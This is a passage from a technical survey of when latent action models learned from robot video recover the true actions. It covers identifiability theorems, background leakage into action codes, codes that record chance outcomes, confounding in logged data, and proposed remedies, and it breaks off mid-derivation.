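| Continuity and distinct effects | Determinism |
| These two and connected use | Disentanglement as well |
| All four | Informativeness as well |

The proof first uses continuity and distinct effects to show that some pair of networks achieves zero error and zero entropy. Any pair that minimizes the objective must therefore also achieve zero on both, at least for the states and actions in the data. Zero entropy makes the inverse model deterministic, meaning that it always puts all its probability on one code.

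The argument for disentanglement uses the probability that the inverse model gives to code 1 when the demonstrator moves left. This probability is either 0 or 1 in every state where demonstrators move left. It also varies continuously with the state, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 within a connected set of states. It is therefore constant across the set, and "left" has the same code throughout.

To see why zero error requires informativeness, suppose "left" and "right" shared a code. In a state where demonstrators take both actions, the forward model would receive the same inputs and make the same prediction for both, but the next observations differ, so its error could not be zero.

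### A gripper on a rail

A gripper that slides along a one-metre rail, with two actions, left and right, illustrates the last two assumptions. Use is connected if the positions where demonstrators move left form one unbroken stretch of the rail, and so do the positions where they move right. Use overlaps if there is at least one position where demonstrators sometimes move left and sometimes move right.

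Suppose a box blocks the middle of the rail, so no recording shows the gripper between 40 and 60 cm. Both strips now have a gap there, which allows the swap described earlier. The forward model can treat code 1 as "left" before the gap and "right" after it with zero training loss, because it can change smoothly from one to the other inside the gap, where it has no data to fit.

If an engineer then labels 20 clips, all from before the gap, the resulting decoder will always be correct for clips from before the gap and always wrong for clips from after it. Labelling clips from both sides would reveal the problem, but a decoder that receives only the code still couldn't exceed 50% accuracy if half the requests came from each side.

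If the engineer removes the box and records new demonstrations along the whole rail, the swap raises the loss above zero. The probability of code 1 for a leftward move would have to fall from 1 to 0 somewhere along the rail, passing through one half at a position that demonstrators visit, where the entropy is 0.69.

Having more codes than actions makes this inconsistency more likely. Suppose demonstrators move right everywhere but never move left in the middle of the rail, so only the upper strip has a gap. With two codes, "right" must keep the same code along the whole rail, which leaves the other for "left". With three codes, "left" can have code 1 before the gap and code 3 after it. A planner may still choose code 1 after the gap, where training has not constrained the forward model's prediction for that code.

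Overlap can also fail when use is connected. For example, demonstrators might always move the gripper towards the middle, going right before 40 cm and left after 60 cm. One code is then enough for both actions, because the forward model can predict the direction from the position. This doesn't harm imitation, but it leaves a planner with no code for moving the gripper away from the middle.

### Two degenerate solutions

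The tidy demonstrators are an example of a more general problem that Lachapelle describes. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the current frame determines the next one. The forward model can then predict that next frame without using the code, and the inverse model can output the same code for every clip. Data from very consistent experts is therefore poor for training a latent action model, even though it is good for imitation learning.

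In theory, a single shared boundary point counts as overlap. If the tidy demonstrators switched direction at exactly 50 cm, the theorem would apply, because a continuous forward model cannot jump at that point. But a real network can fit a very steep change between two recorded positions, so a validator should look for states in which demonstrators clearly took both actions.

In the other degenerate solution, the code copies the next frame. Lachapelle points out that this violates disentanglement, since the next frame depends on the current state as well as the action. A finite set of codes rules this solution out. His theorem could explain why discrete codes work well in practice, but it does not cover continuous codes, including those limited by noise or sparsity.

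It does not quite cover standard discrete codes either. Vector quantization does not output probabilities, so the code can change abruptly between neighbouring states. Lachapelle conjectures that this can in principle let codes swap meanings, even when the states in which each action is used are connected, but leaves the question open.

### When the same action can have different results

A robot is more likely to violate the assumption of deterministic transitions than any of the others. Suppose an operator waits half the time and issues "lift" the other half, and that on a "lift" command the gripper raises the cup 60% of the time and slips off it 40%. The video then shows three kinds of transition: nothing happens (50%), the cup rises (30%), or the gripper rises without the cup (20%).

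With three codes, training reaches zero loss by giving each kind of transition its own code. The planner can then choose the code for a successful lift and predict that the lift will always succeed, although the underlying command succeeds 60% of the time.

With two codes, something has to share, and the squared error decides what. Merging two groups with frequencies $w_1$ and $w_2$, whose frames differ by a squared distance $d^2$, adds an error of

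$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1 + w_2}\, d^2$$

Suppose the cup fills twice as many pixels as the gripper, so that moving the gripper alone changes the frame by 1 unit and moving the cup alone changes it by 2. Merging successful lifts with slips adds an error of $0.12 \times 2 = 0.24$. Merging slips with waiting adds only 0.14, so training merges those instead. The two codes then represent "the cup rises" and "the cup stays", although the operator's actions were "lift" and "wait".

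Real commands are often continuous as well. A gripper's force can take any value in a range, so eight codes must each cover many forces, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Learning from demonstrators who differ

Schur's theorem allows random results, but it requires the data to record who was demonstrating, because one demonstrator is not enough. Suppose the cup rises in half of the clips. Lifting might always work, with the operator lifting half the time, or the operator might choose equally between two actions that raise the cup 75% and 25% of the time. The clips can't distinguish these explanations because both predict 50%.

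If several people operate the same robot and the cup rises more often for some of them, those people must be choosing differently, provided that identity makes no difference except through the choice of action. Write $\pi_e(a \mid o)$ for the probability that demonstrator $e$ takes action $a$ after observation $o$. Then

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_{a=1}^{k} p(o' \mid o, a)\, \pi_e(a \mid o)$$

We can measure the left side from video. Both factors on the right are unknown, but each action has the same effect for every demonstrator. For a fixed $o$, the equation is a matrix factorization, $P = T\,\Pi$. Each column of $P$ holds one demonstrator's outcome rates, each column of $T$ holds one action's outcome rates, and $\Pi$ contains the demonstrators' policies.

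Take two actions and three operators. For Ana the cup rises 80% of the time, for Ben 10% and for Carla 45%. One factorization is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.10 & 0.45 \\ 0.20 & 0.90 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, one action raises the cup 80% of the time and the other 10%. Ana always takes the first, Ben always takes the second, and Carla alternates. But the unlabelled data would fit equally well if one action always worked, the other never did, and Ana took the effective one 80% of the time.

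Schur chooses between such explanations by minimizing $\det(T^\top T)$, which measures how far apart the actions' effects are. With two outcomes, this is the square of the difference between the two success rates, which is $0.7^2 = 0.49$ for the first explanation and 1 for the second. No explanation with a value below 0.49 can fit the data, because the observed success rates run from 10% to 80% and a mixture of two actions always has a success rate between theirs.

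### How different the demonstrators must be

This choice is correct only if the demonstrators are diverse enough. Schur takes the exact condition, "sufficiently scattered", from *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017). With three actions, each demonstrator's policy can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle whose corners are the actions. The convex hull of these points must contain the triangle's inscribed circle, and its boundary may touch the circle only where the triangle's sides do.

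The condition can hold even if no demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. With three actions, six demonstrators meet it if each takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and together they cover every choice of main and secondary action. A 60 to 40 split fails, and the threshold is a two-thirds share for the main action. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the policies must reach every side of the triangle of possible action mixes, so for each action there must be demonstrators who never take it in that state.

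With only two actions, the condition is as strict as it can be, because the triangle shrinks to a line segment and the policies must reach both ends. One policy must always lift and another must always wait. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) describes the same requirement in satellite imaging as the "pure-pixel assumption" that, for each material in the image, some pixel contains only that material.

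Suppose instead that Ana lifts 90% of the time and Ben 20%. Their cups rise 73% and 24% of the time, and the method takes those figures to be the effects of the two actions. It therefore estimates a difference of 49 percentage points, when the true difference is 70. The video can't reveal this error, because it would look the same if 73% and 24% were correct. Schur describes the principle as conservative, in that it attributes no more to the actions than it must to explain the data. That is less reassuring when the outcome is harmful, such as a broken cup, because the method would then underestimate the harm.

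The assumption about identity matters just as much. Suppose Ana and Ben both always issue "lift", but Ana's gripper has new rubber pads and Ben's pads are worn smooth. Their cups could rise 80% and 10% of the time, and the method would again find two actions. Neither would correspond to a command, because the difference comes from the pads, which the planner cannot choose. With internet video, the uploading account could serve as the demonstrator's identity, but kitchens and cameras usually differ between accounts too.

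### What remains ambiguous

The factorization does not determine the order of the actions, so the relabelling ambiguity remains. Since the method treats each state separately, the order could differ from one state to the next. Schur shows that the order is the same in every state if the actions' effects vary continuously and remain distinct, the recovered effects are also continuous, and the space of observations is connected. A single relabelling then applies everywhere, and a few labelled clips are enough to determine it. If the space consists of two disconnected pieces, each piece needs its own labels.

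If two actions have the same effect in some state, no method can tell them apart in that state. When the demonstrators are diverse enough, Schur's method can still recover the distinct effects and the total probability of the actions that produce each one.

Different success rates are enough to identify the actions, however, even if the actions look alike. The firm grip discussed earlier held the cup 95% of the time, and the light grip held it 40% of the time. Video of operators who each use only one of the grips could reveal both rates.

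But knowing the outcome rates is not enough to identify the grip used in each clip. If an operator uses the two grips equally often and the cup stays in the hand, the chance that the grip was firm is $0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40)$, or about 70%. An inverse model that assigns one code to each clip would therefore mislabel some clips. A planner in this setting needs the recovered outcome rates instead of a forward model trained on those labels.

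Schur also proposes a training loss for neural networks. One term keeps the actions' effects close together, and another stops the learned policies from becoming too similar. He presents the loss as a practical substitute for the exact problem, so the theorem does not guarantee its results on a finite dataset. The number of actions also has to be known in advance.

### Separating the causes of an action from the rest of the scene

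Even when a dataset records actions, it can still be unclear which parts of the scene the demonstrator was responding to. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in world action models, which use one internal description of the scene both to predict future frames and to generate actions. In a block-stacking task, for example, the model must represent the tablecloth to predict frames but doesn't need it to stack the blocks. A model can fit the demonstrations well without separating the details it needs for acting from those it needs only for prediction.

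A small example shows why, and how sparsity helps. Let $s_1$ be the block's position and $s_2$ the tablecloth's, and suppose the demonstrator's action is $a = s_1$. A model could instead represent the scene by the sum $u = s_1 + s_2$ and the difference $w = s_1 - s_2$. This would lose no information and would reproduce the action exactly as $(u + w)/2$. But each new variable mixes the positions of the block and the tablecloth, and the action depends on two variables instead of one.

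Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits the data uses at least as many variables for an action as the true mechanism does. If training also prevents it from using more, those variables contain all the causes of the demonstrated actions and nothing else. This holds even if the tablecloth's position is correlated with the block's.

The result identifies the causes only as a group. If the action depends on the positions of two blocks, the model may represent their sum and difference rather than each position separately. Cheng and colleagues call this the main limitation and note that precise interventions would need the individual variables.

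One of their conditions is that the way an action depends on its causes must vary enough between states. An action such as $s_1 + s_2$ fails this condition because a single variable holding the sum is enough to determine it. The actions in their synthetic test also fail, since each is a weighted sum of four variables whose relative weights never change. The method still recovered the group almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, perhaps because the eight action dimensions weighted the four variables differently. So the condition, though sufficient for recovery, is probably not necessary.

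On 17 simulated kitchen tasks, adding a sparse path to an existing robot model raised average success from 24% to 43%. The model kept its ordinary path from the whole image to the action, so the theorem does not strictly apply. On the four tasks where it did best, it succeeded 71% of the time. Its success rate fell to 60% when it could use only the image regions the sparse path had selected, and to 25% with an equal number of random regions. The method helps a planner look for confounding by showing what influenced the demonstrators' choices, but it does not establish what those choices caused.

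Recorded actions can also help identify the state in joint-embedding models, which predict a compact encoding of the next observation instead of its pixels. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that such a model can recover each of $d$ hidden variables separately, up to order and rescaling, if $2d + 1$ actions change the transitions in sufficiently different ways. In their Gaussian version, the actions must also change how noisy the transitions are, so commands that only move an arm by different distances would not be enough. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, recover the state up to a rotation without using actions, but within the class of worlds they study, this works only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. Planning in the rotated state then gives the same plans as planning in the true state, provided that rotation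 does not change the costs and the planner has the correct transitions.

### Identified, but wrong about a new command

All these theorems concern the process that produced the training data. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a model can be fully identified from such data and still mispredict what a new action does. Their example is generous to the learner, which receives data from two known kinds of intervention as well as passive observation. There are two hidden variables, and in the true model $A$ causes $B$:

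| Action | Average of $A$ | Average of $B$ | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| $a_3$ | 1 | 1 | No |

The training data are enough to recover both variables, up to order and scale, and the direction of causation. The resulting model predicts that setting the average of $A$ to 1 will bring the average of $B$ to 0.5, as $a_1$ did. The new action $a_3$ also sets the average of $A$ to 1 and counts as the same intervention as $a_1$ under both the perfect and the single-variable interpretations, but the average of $B$ under $a_3$ is 1.

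For a robot, $A$ might be how far the arm pulls a drawer out, and $B$ how far the cups inside slide. A new command that pulls the drawer equally far but with a jerk would move the cups further, and the earlier data would not show this. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that we need assumptions about every action that might be taken later, as well as about the training environments.

Lachapelle's theorem has a similar limit even for familiar actions. Its guarantee that the forward model predicts an action's effects correctly covers only the states where demonstrators took that action. If they never moved left near the end of the rail, the model's prediction for "left" there can be badly wrong even when the code for "left" is perfectly identified.

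### Which assumptions can be tested

Unlabelled video alone can test very few of these assumptions. Clips with recorded commands can test more, as can trials in which the robot repeats a command from the same starting position.

| Assumption | Test it or argue for it? |
|---|---|
| The codes form a finite set, at least as large as the set of actions | Check the design. The number of actions is known for a robot with a fixed list of commands but not for internet video. |
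| The same action in the same state has the same result (Lachapelle) | Test by resetting the scene and repeating each command. |
| Different actions have visibly different results (Lachapelle) | Test by issuing each pair of commands from the same start. Schur needs only outcome rates that are different enough. |
| Effects vary continuously with the state | Test by moving the cup slightly. Expect failures at points of contact, where a millimetre can decide whether the gripper catches the rim. |
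| Use of each action is connected, and use of each pair overlaps (Lachapelle) | Test with labelled clips from across the workspace. Unlabelled video can reveal only places that nobody visited. |
| Demonstrators are diverse enough (Schur) | Test with labelled clips from each demonstrator. |
| Identity matters only through the choice of action (Schur) | Argue from how people collected the data. The data can sometimes refute it: if a robot has two commands, the rank of $P$ cannot exceed 2. |
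| Each action depends on its causes in sufficiently varied ways (Cheng and colleagues) | Argue, since the true causes are unknown. |
| New commands work like those in the training data | Argue, until someone issues them and measures the results. |

Labelled clips can also test disentanglement directly, by showing whether a code keeps its meaning from state to state. Suppose the meaning of code 5 changes in 10% of the states where it occurs. A random sample of $n$ labelled clips with code 5 misses all of those states with probability $0.9^n$, which falls below 5% at 29 clips. Testing eight codes this way takes 232 clips. If the meaning changes in only 1% of states, each code needs 299 clips. These figures apply only to states that demonstrators visited, and a planner may reach other states.

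## When the code carries more than the action

A code can contain more than the action. Suppose each code is a short vector, and a simple formula recovers the robot's command from it everywhere in the workspace. The vector may also record that a curtain moved, or that the cup happened not to slip. When a planner sets the vector, it predicts that the curtain will move or the cup won't slip, but the robot can issue only the command.

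### Why training rewards background motion

A change is *exogenous* if the agent's action did not cause it. The training loss weights curtain pixels and gripper pixels equally, so describing an exogenous change lowers the loss as much as describing an equally large effect of the action.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what the code captures when both networks are linear. In their model the next observation is $o' = o + q + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is the effect of the action and $\varepsilon$ is the exogenous change. The inverse model computes $z = Co + Do'$, and the forward model predicts $\hat o' = Ao + Bz$. Substituting gives the prediction error:

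$$o' - \hat o' = (I - A - BC - BD)\,o + (I - BD)(q + \varepsilon)$$

Training can choose $A$ so that the first term vanishes. If neither kind of change is correlated with the current frame, this is the best choice, and the loss becomes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(I - BD)(q + \varepsilon)\big\|^2$$

The matrix $BD$ can reproduce only as many directions of change as the code has numbers. Minimizing this loss is therefore principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. The formula contains $q$ and $\varepsilon$ only as a sum, so training cannot separate them.

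Suppose the code is a single number and the scene has two independent directions of change, the gripper's movement with variance 1 and the curtain's with variance 4.

| What the code records | Average squared error that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| The gripper | 4 |
| The curtain | 1 |

A code that mixes the two leaves an error between 1 and 4, so training produces a code that records only the curtain. The loss has fallen by 80%, but the code carries no information about the action. A planner searching over this code would choose among futures that differ only in where the curtain hangs.

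A code with two numbers reduces the error to zero, but the numbers may be the sum and difference of the two movements, as with the block and the tablecloth. Changing either number alone would then change both predicted movements.

Very consistent demonstrators make actions harder to identify, and they also make the code more likely to encode the curtain instead of the action. If the current frame predicts three quarters of the variance in their actions, the remaining variance is only 0.25, compared with 4 for the curtain. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend data from demonstrators who behave more randomly.

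They also ran simulations with eight-dimensional actions. The code captured the action first when other agents' movements were half as strong as the action's effects, but it captured those movements first when they were twice as strong. In the latter case, no code size excluded them. Noise spread evenly over the whole observation, as from a camera sensor, did little harm even at half the action's strength.

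### A smaller code is not a cleaner one

Bu and colleagues list the usual limits on a code's capacity as defences against leakage, but these limits restrict how much information gets through, not what it is about. In the curtain example, cutting the code from two numbers to one removes the information about the gripper and keeps the information about the curtain.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They trained on simulated running and hopping robots, with moving background videos, a shaking camera and changing colours as distractors. Quantization hurt the codes even on clean footage. Removing it fixed the clean case but made almost no difference with distractors. Increasing the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 helped much more, improving the recovery of true actions 2.5-fold. They reasoned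 that the inverse model cannot separate control from noise without labels, so the best hope is a code that captures everything, including the action.

They measured recovery with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the true action from the code. As they point out, a probe can show that the code contains the action, but not that it contains nothing else. An imitating policy may waste capacity on any extra numbers in the code or learn spurious correlations from them. Extra numbers can cause more harm in planning, because the planner can set each one to whatever value makes its prediction look best.

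### Leakage from the next frame

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, divide the scene explicitly. An endogenous state $s$ contains what the agent's actions control, and an exogenous state $\xi$ contains the rest, which changes by its own rules:

$$T(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = T_s(s' \mid s, a)\; T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

In a kitchen, $s$ would include the gripper and the cup, and $\xi$ would include the curtain, the light and people walking past. Lee and colleagues also assume that demonstrators ignore $\xi$ when choosing an action. A demonstrator who stops lifting because a child runs past violates this assumption, which creates confounding as well as leakage.

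They prove that, in the linear model, no code that minimizes the loss is independent of the next exogenous state $\xi'$, provided that exogenous change varies in every direction of the observation space. Suppose a code that minimized the loss were independent of $\xi'$. The forward model would have no information about $\xi'$, so it would make errors in the part of the frame that the code can influence. A different inverse model could encode that part of the next frame, which would reduce the error there to zero without raising it anywhere else. The original code therefore did not minimize the loss.

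The condition about every direction matters. In the curtain example, the background varies along only one direction, and if its variance were 0.25 instead of 4, the best one-number code would record only the gripper. In real footage, lighting changes also affect the gripper's pixels, so some leakage is probably unavoidable, but it may be small.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the codes in a working system carry more than the action. They used LAPA's latent action model and robot recordings from the Bridge V2 dataset, paired with altered copies in which a different, simulated robot makes the same movements. The robot's appearance served as the exogenous state. The inverse model received the original current frame and the *altered* next frame, and produced a code. The forward model received that code and the original current frame. If the code held only the movement, the prediction would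 show the original robot after moving.

Instead, the prediction resembled the altered robot. Lee and colleagues measured the match in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error:

| Comparison | Drop |
|---|---|
| Predicting the true next frame: swapped input against normal input | 7.3 dB |
| Predicting the altered next frame: swapped input against altered frames throughout | 1.9 dB |
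| Control: altered frames throughout against original frames throughout | 1.4 dB |

A 7.3 dB drop means about 5.4 times the squared error, and a 1.9 dB drop means about 1.5 times. The control shows that the altered pictures were only slightly harder for the model, so that difficulty cannot explain the large drop.

But robots do not change bodies between two frames of a real video, and the control does not account for this unnatural change. The experiment shows that the code can carry the next frame's appearance and that the forward model will use it. It does not measure how much appearance the code carries in ordinary clips. The scene-cut test, which splices in a frame from another video, has a similar design.

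A good result on such a test can also be misleading, because a forward model that ignored its codes would show no leakage. Ayalew and colleagues therefore read their own leakage score alongside a measure of how strongly the predictions depend on the code.

### Codes that encode luck

A code can also record whether an action succeeded, as the slipping gripper example showed. Unlike information about the curtain, this concerns the object the robot is handling.

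Suppose a robot can either throw a block into a bin or place it there. Throwing succeeds 60% of the time, for a reward of 10, while placing succeeds 90% of the time, for a reward of 8. A failed attempt gets no reward. If the inverse model gives successful and failed attempts different codes, the planner finds one code for a successful throw and another for a successful placement.

| | Throw | Place |
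|---|---|---|
| Reward predicted for the code | 10 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 90% |
| True average reward | 6 | 7.2 |

The planner chooses the throw, expecting 10. It gets 6 on average, and would have got 7.2 by placing the block. More footage would not help, because the prediction is correct for every clip with that code. The mistake is treating the code as something the robot can bring about, when the decoder can only issue "throw".

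Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, state a condition that rules this out. Once the past, the current state and the real action are known, the code must give no further information about the next state or the reward. For the next state, leaving out the past for brevity, the condition is

$$I(s'; z \mid s, a) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The codes for the throw violate this condition by 0.97 bits, which is all the uncertainty there is about whether a throw will land. With recorded commands, an engineer can look for the problem directly by checking whether the code still predicts which throws landed. If it does, the code may be recording chance, or perhaps a hidden fact such as the block's weight. The robot cannot set either one.

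Yang and colleagues also explain why a capacity penalty does not solve the problem. A strong penalty removes information about future actions from the code, while a weak one still lets the code carry information about chance outcomes. They suggest maximizing over what the agent controls and averaging over what it does not. In one of their examples, one action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and another always gives 10. A policy that aims for the highest return in the data takes the first action, even though its average reward is 1.

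The same fault affects policies that take a desired return as an input. Methods such as Decision Transformer learn which action usually preceded a given return, and the user then asks for a high one. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that the training data contain equally often. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the episodes that paid 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble, so a policy asked for a return of 1 copies that mixture. Its average return is

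$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

however much data it has.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that the goal was achieved does not change the odds of what the environment did along the way. Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes while penalizing any grouping that helps predict the environment's random outcomes, then conditions the policy on a group's *average* return. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable average, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found similar overoptimism in simulated driving, where an unlucky outcome can be a crash.

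Some planners that search over codes depend on luck playing no part in the outcome. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner in which the starting state and the codes fix the entire predicted trajectory, including the rewards. The paper notes that such a plan can be carried out in a deterministic environment. The planner also penalizes unlikely sequences of codes. This penalty would probably exclude the 1-in-100 payoff, but it would be much less likely to exclude the throw, because the code for a successful throw would appear in 30% of clips if demonstrators threw half the time.

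*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a planner whose codes stand for short sequences of actions. The same action sequence from the same state could get different codes just because the returns differed, and the planner would then favour the codes with high returns. The paper's system assigns codes without using the return. During the search, it samples several possible continuations for each code and averages them. It consistently outperformed Jiang and colleagues' planner on control tasks with added randomness, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

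For the throw, averaging gives $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, so the planner correctly chooses to place the block. But averaging requires knowing how often each code follows the command "throw", and the methods of Yang, Paster and Luo all learn from data with recorded actions. Unlabelled video of one demonstrator is not enough to determine that frequency, as the cup-lifting clips showed.

### Adding a few action labels

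Most remedies for leakage target exogenous change. They would not fix the leakage in the throw example, because the block is in the part of the scene the agent controls. Lee and colleagues' analysis even assumes that the same action in the same endogenous state always has the same result.

The most direct remedy is to add a loss term that penalizes codes from which a linear map cannot recover the true action. In the curtain example, if this term has weight $w$, the curtain code's loss becomes $1 + w$ while the gripper code's stays at 4, so training switches to the gripper once $w$ exceeds 3. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to overcome strong exogenous movement. Their proof covers only an idealized case in which the labels dominate training and the background's effects do not overlap with the action's.

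Decoders need some labelled clips anyway, and Nikulin and colleagues reused those for supervision. Labels for 2.5% of the data raised average performance 4.2-fold, to 44% of what a policy trained on a fully labelled dataset achieved. The labels also made small codes workable. Reducing the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered the supervised model's performance by 16% and the unsupervised model's by 63%.

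The gain seems to depend on having unlabelled video of the same kind of robot. When Nikulin and colleagues trained on video of three robots and used labels from a fourth, they did no better than ordinary imitation from those labels alone. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn a robot's codes from videos of people.

### Masking the background

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses masks instead of labels. Given a box around the agent in the first frame, a segmentation model marks the agent's pixels throughout the video, and the loss counts errors only on those pixels. The networks still receive the whole frame, but describing the curtain no longer lowers the loss.

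With these automatic masks, returns on simulated walking robots with distractors rose from 8% to 36% of the expert's. A version of Nikulin and colleagues' method with 128,000 action labels reached 57%. On robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, the success rate rose from 64% to 83% of the expert's, compared with 78% for the labelled method. The codes stayed better than those of the other label-free methods even when the masks were several pixels too large or too small.

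The method assumes that the agent's pixels depend on the agent's state and not on the background. A shadow on the arm, a reflection on the arm, or a moving camera breaks this assumption.

A mask that covers only the arm also makes planning harder, because the loss doesn't train the forward model to predict the cup. Even if the codes are good, the planner would need another world model to predict how they affect the cup.

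### Changing what the model predicts

Another approach gives the forward model a cleaner target than the next frame. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) first tested the ideal case in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*. They recorded simulated robot-arm tasks twice, with and without a moving background. The networks received the cluttered frames, but the forward model had to predict the clean version of the next frame. Success rates, which distractors had reduced almost to zero, returned to the level for clean footage. The same networks could therefore learn good codes from cluttered input when the target was clean.

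Outside a simulator, there is no clean version of each frame to predict. One substitute is to prompt a vision-language model to ignore the background and focus on the arm and the relevant object, then use its internal representation of each frame as the target. With Molmo, this raised the success rate up to six-fold. Unlike a mask of the arm alone, the prompt includes the object.

This approach relies on the prompt to filter the representation, but how well that worked varied a great deal between models, and some newer models did worse than older ones. Training the codes required no action labels, but the researchers used true actions to choose the best models and prompts. Someone without labels would have to guess which to use.

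The six-fold gain is also hard to compare with the rise from 64% to 83% that Fechner and colleagues report on a similar benchmark. In the vision-language experiments, the camera was further back and showed more of the distracting video, and the unmodified method barely worked.

### Better visual features

A model can also work with features from a pretrained vision network throughout, instead of pixels. This may help because, according to Lee and colleagues, the average strength of the exogenous noise is the product of how often the exogenous state changes and how strongly the features respond when it does. The footage determines how often the state changes, but an engineer can choose features that respond less to those changes. In a simulated running task with changing colours and viewpoints, training a vision encoder jointly with the latent action model raised the normalized return from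 0.05 to 0.15.

The evidence on DINOv2, a widely used vision network, is mixed. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Bridge V2, its features reduced leakage and made the codes more accurate. But in the vision-language experiments, which had videos of people and other moving things in the background, DINOv2 and the similar network CLIP gave the worst codes of all the pretrained models. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that such networks may attend to moving objects without distinguishing the ones the robot controls. That could explain the difference, since the exogenous change in Lee and colleagues' leakage test was the robot's appearance. DINOv2's features may ignore that change but still respond strongly to background motion.

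### Recording the same action twice

Lee and colleagues also analyse training on pairs of recordings that show the same movement under different exogenous conditions. The inverse model computes the code from one recording, and the forward model uses it to predict the next frame of the other. Suppose the gripper moves identically in both recordings but the curtains move independently. A code that records the first curtain does not help predict the second, so the full error of 5 remains. Recording the gripper reduces the error to 4, so training now favours a code that records the gripper, even though the curtain varies more. This method needs synchronized pairs, for example from two cameras. Anything that moves in both recordings can still enter the code, so a person who walks through both camera views would count as part of the action.

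Lee and colleagues compared this method with action labels and DINOv2 features, using the same architecture on Bridge V2:

| Training | Error in recovering the arm's movement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Next frame only | 0.419 | +0.69 dB |
| With action labels | 0.120 | −3.95 dB |
| With paired recordings | 0.359 | −3.18 dB |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 dB |

Always guessing the average movement gives an error of 1. Leakage is positive when the prediction in the swap test is closer to the altered frame than to the true one.

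All three remedies reduced leakage by a similar amount, but only the labels made the arm's movement easy to recover, so keeping the background out of a code does not ensure that the code contains the action. The errors in the table cover only the arm's change in position. Lee and colleagues left out its rotation and the opening and closing of the gripper because no model predicted those better than guessing the average, a failure they attribute to the small dataset. A planner using these codes to pick up a cup could move the arm into place but would have no reliable way to choose when to close the gripper.

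## When logged data reveal an action's effect

Even if a code stands for exactly one command everywhere and carries no other information, a forward model trained on logged data can get the command's effect wrong. The model learns the effect from cases where demonstrators chose the command, and whatever led them to choose it may also have affected the outcome.

Suppose operators lift objects with a robot arm that has a strong grip and a weak grip, each with its own code. The operators feel an object's weight through the controls, but the camera doesn't show it. Half the objects are heavy. The operators use the strong grip on 90% of the heavy objects and 10% of the light ones.

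| Share of objects dropped | Strong grip | Weak grip |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy objects | 30% | 60% |
| Light objects | 5% | 10% |
| In the logs | 27.5% | 15% |
| If the robot used this grip on every object | 17.5% | 35% |

The strong grip halves the drop rate for both heavy and light objects. In the logs, however, its overall drop rate is nearly twice the weak grip's, because 90% of the objects that operators lifted with it were heavy. It dropped 30% of heavy objects and 5% of light ones, so its overall drop rate was $0.9 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 27.5\%$.

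A forward model that perfectly fits these logs predicts a drop rate of 27.5% for the strong grip and 15% for the weak one. A planner using this model would always pick the weak grip and would drop 35% of the objects. More logs from the same operators would not correct the mistake.

### When the logs are right

In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) give four conditions under which the logged transition equals the one that setting the action would produce. They derive this result as groundwork for a planner that makes counterfactual comparisons. Here $h$ is the recorded history up to now, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state.

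- **Consistency.** Whenever demonstrators took $a$, the outcome was the one that setting $a$ would have produced. This fails if the robot's strong grip is tighter than the operators' strong grip.
- **Coverage**, which statisticians call positivity. Demonstrators sometimes took $a$ after history $h$.
- **A change to the action alone.** Setting the action replaces the demonstrator's choice and leaves the physics as it was.
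- **No hidden confounding.** Among cases with the same $h$, the demonstrator's choice gives no information about what any action would have led to.

The derivation is short. Let $x$ stand for the hidden physical facts, such as an object's weight. Leaving out the paper's graph of contacts between objects, the result of setting the action is

$$p(s' \mid h, do(a)) = \int p(s' \mid h, a, x)\; p(x \mid h)\, dx$$

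and the transition in the logs is

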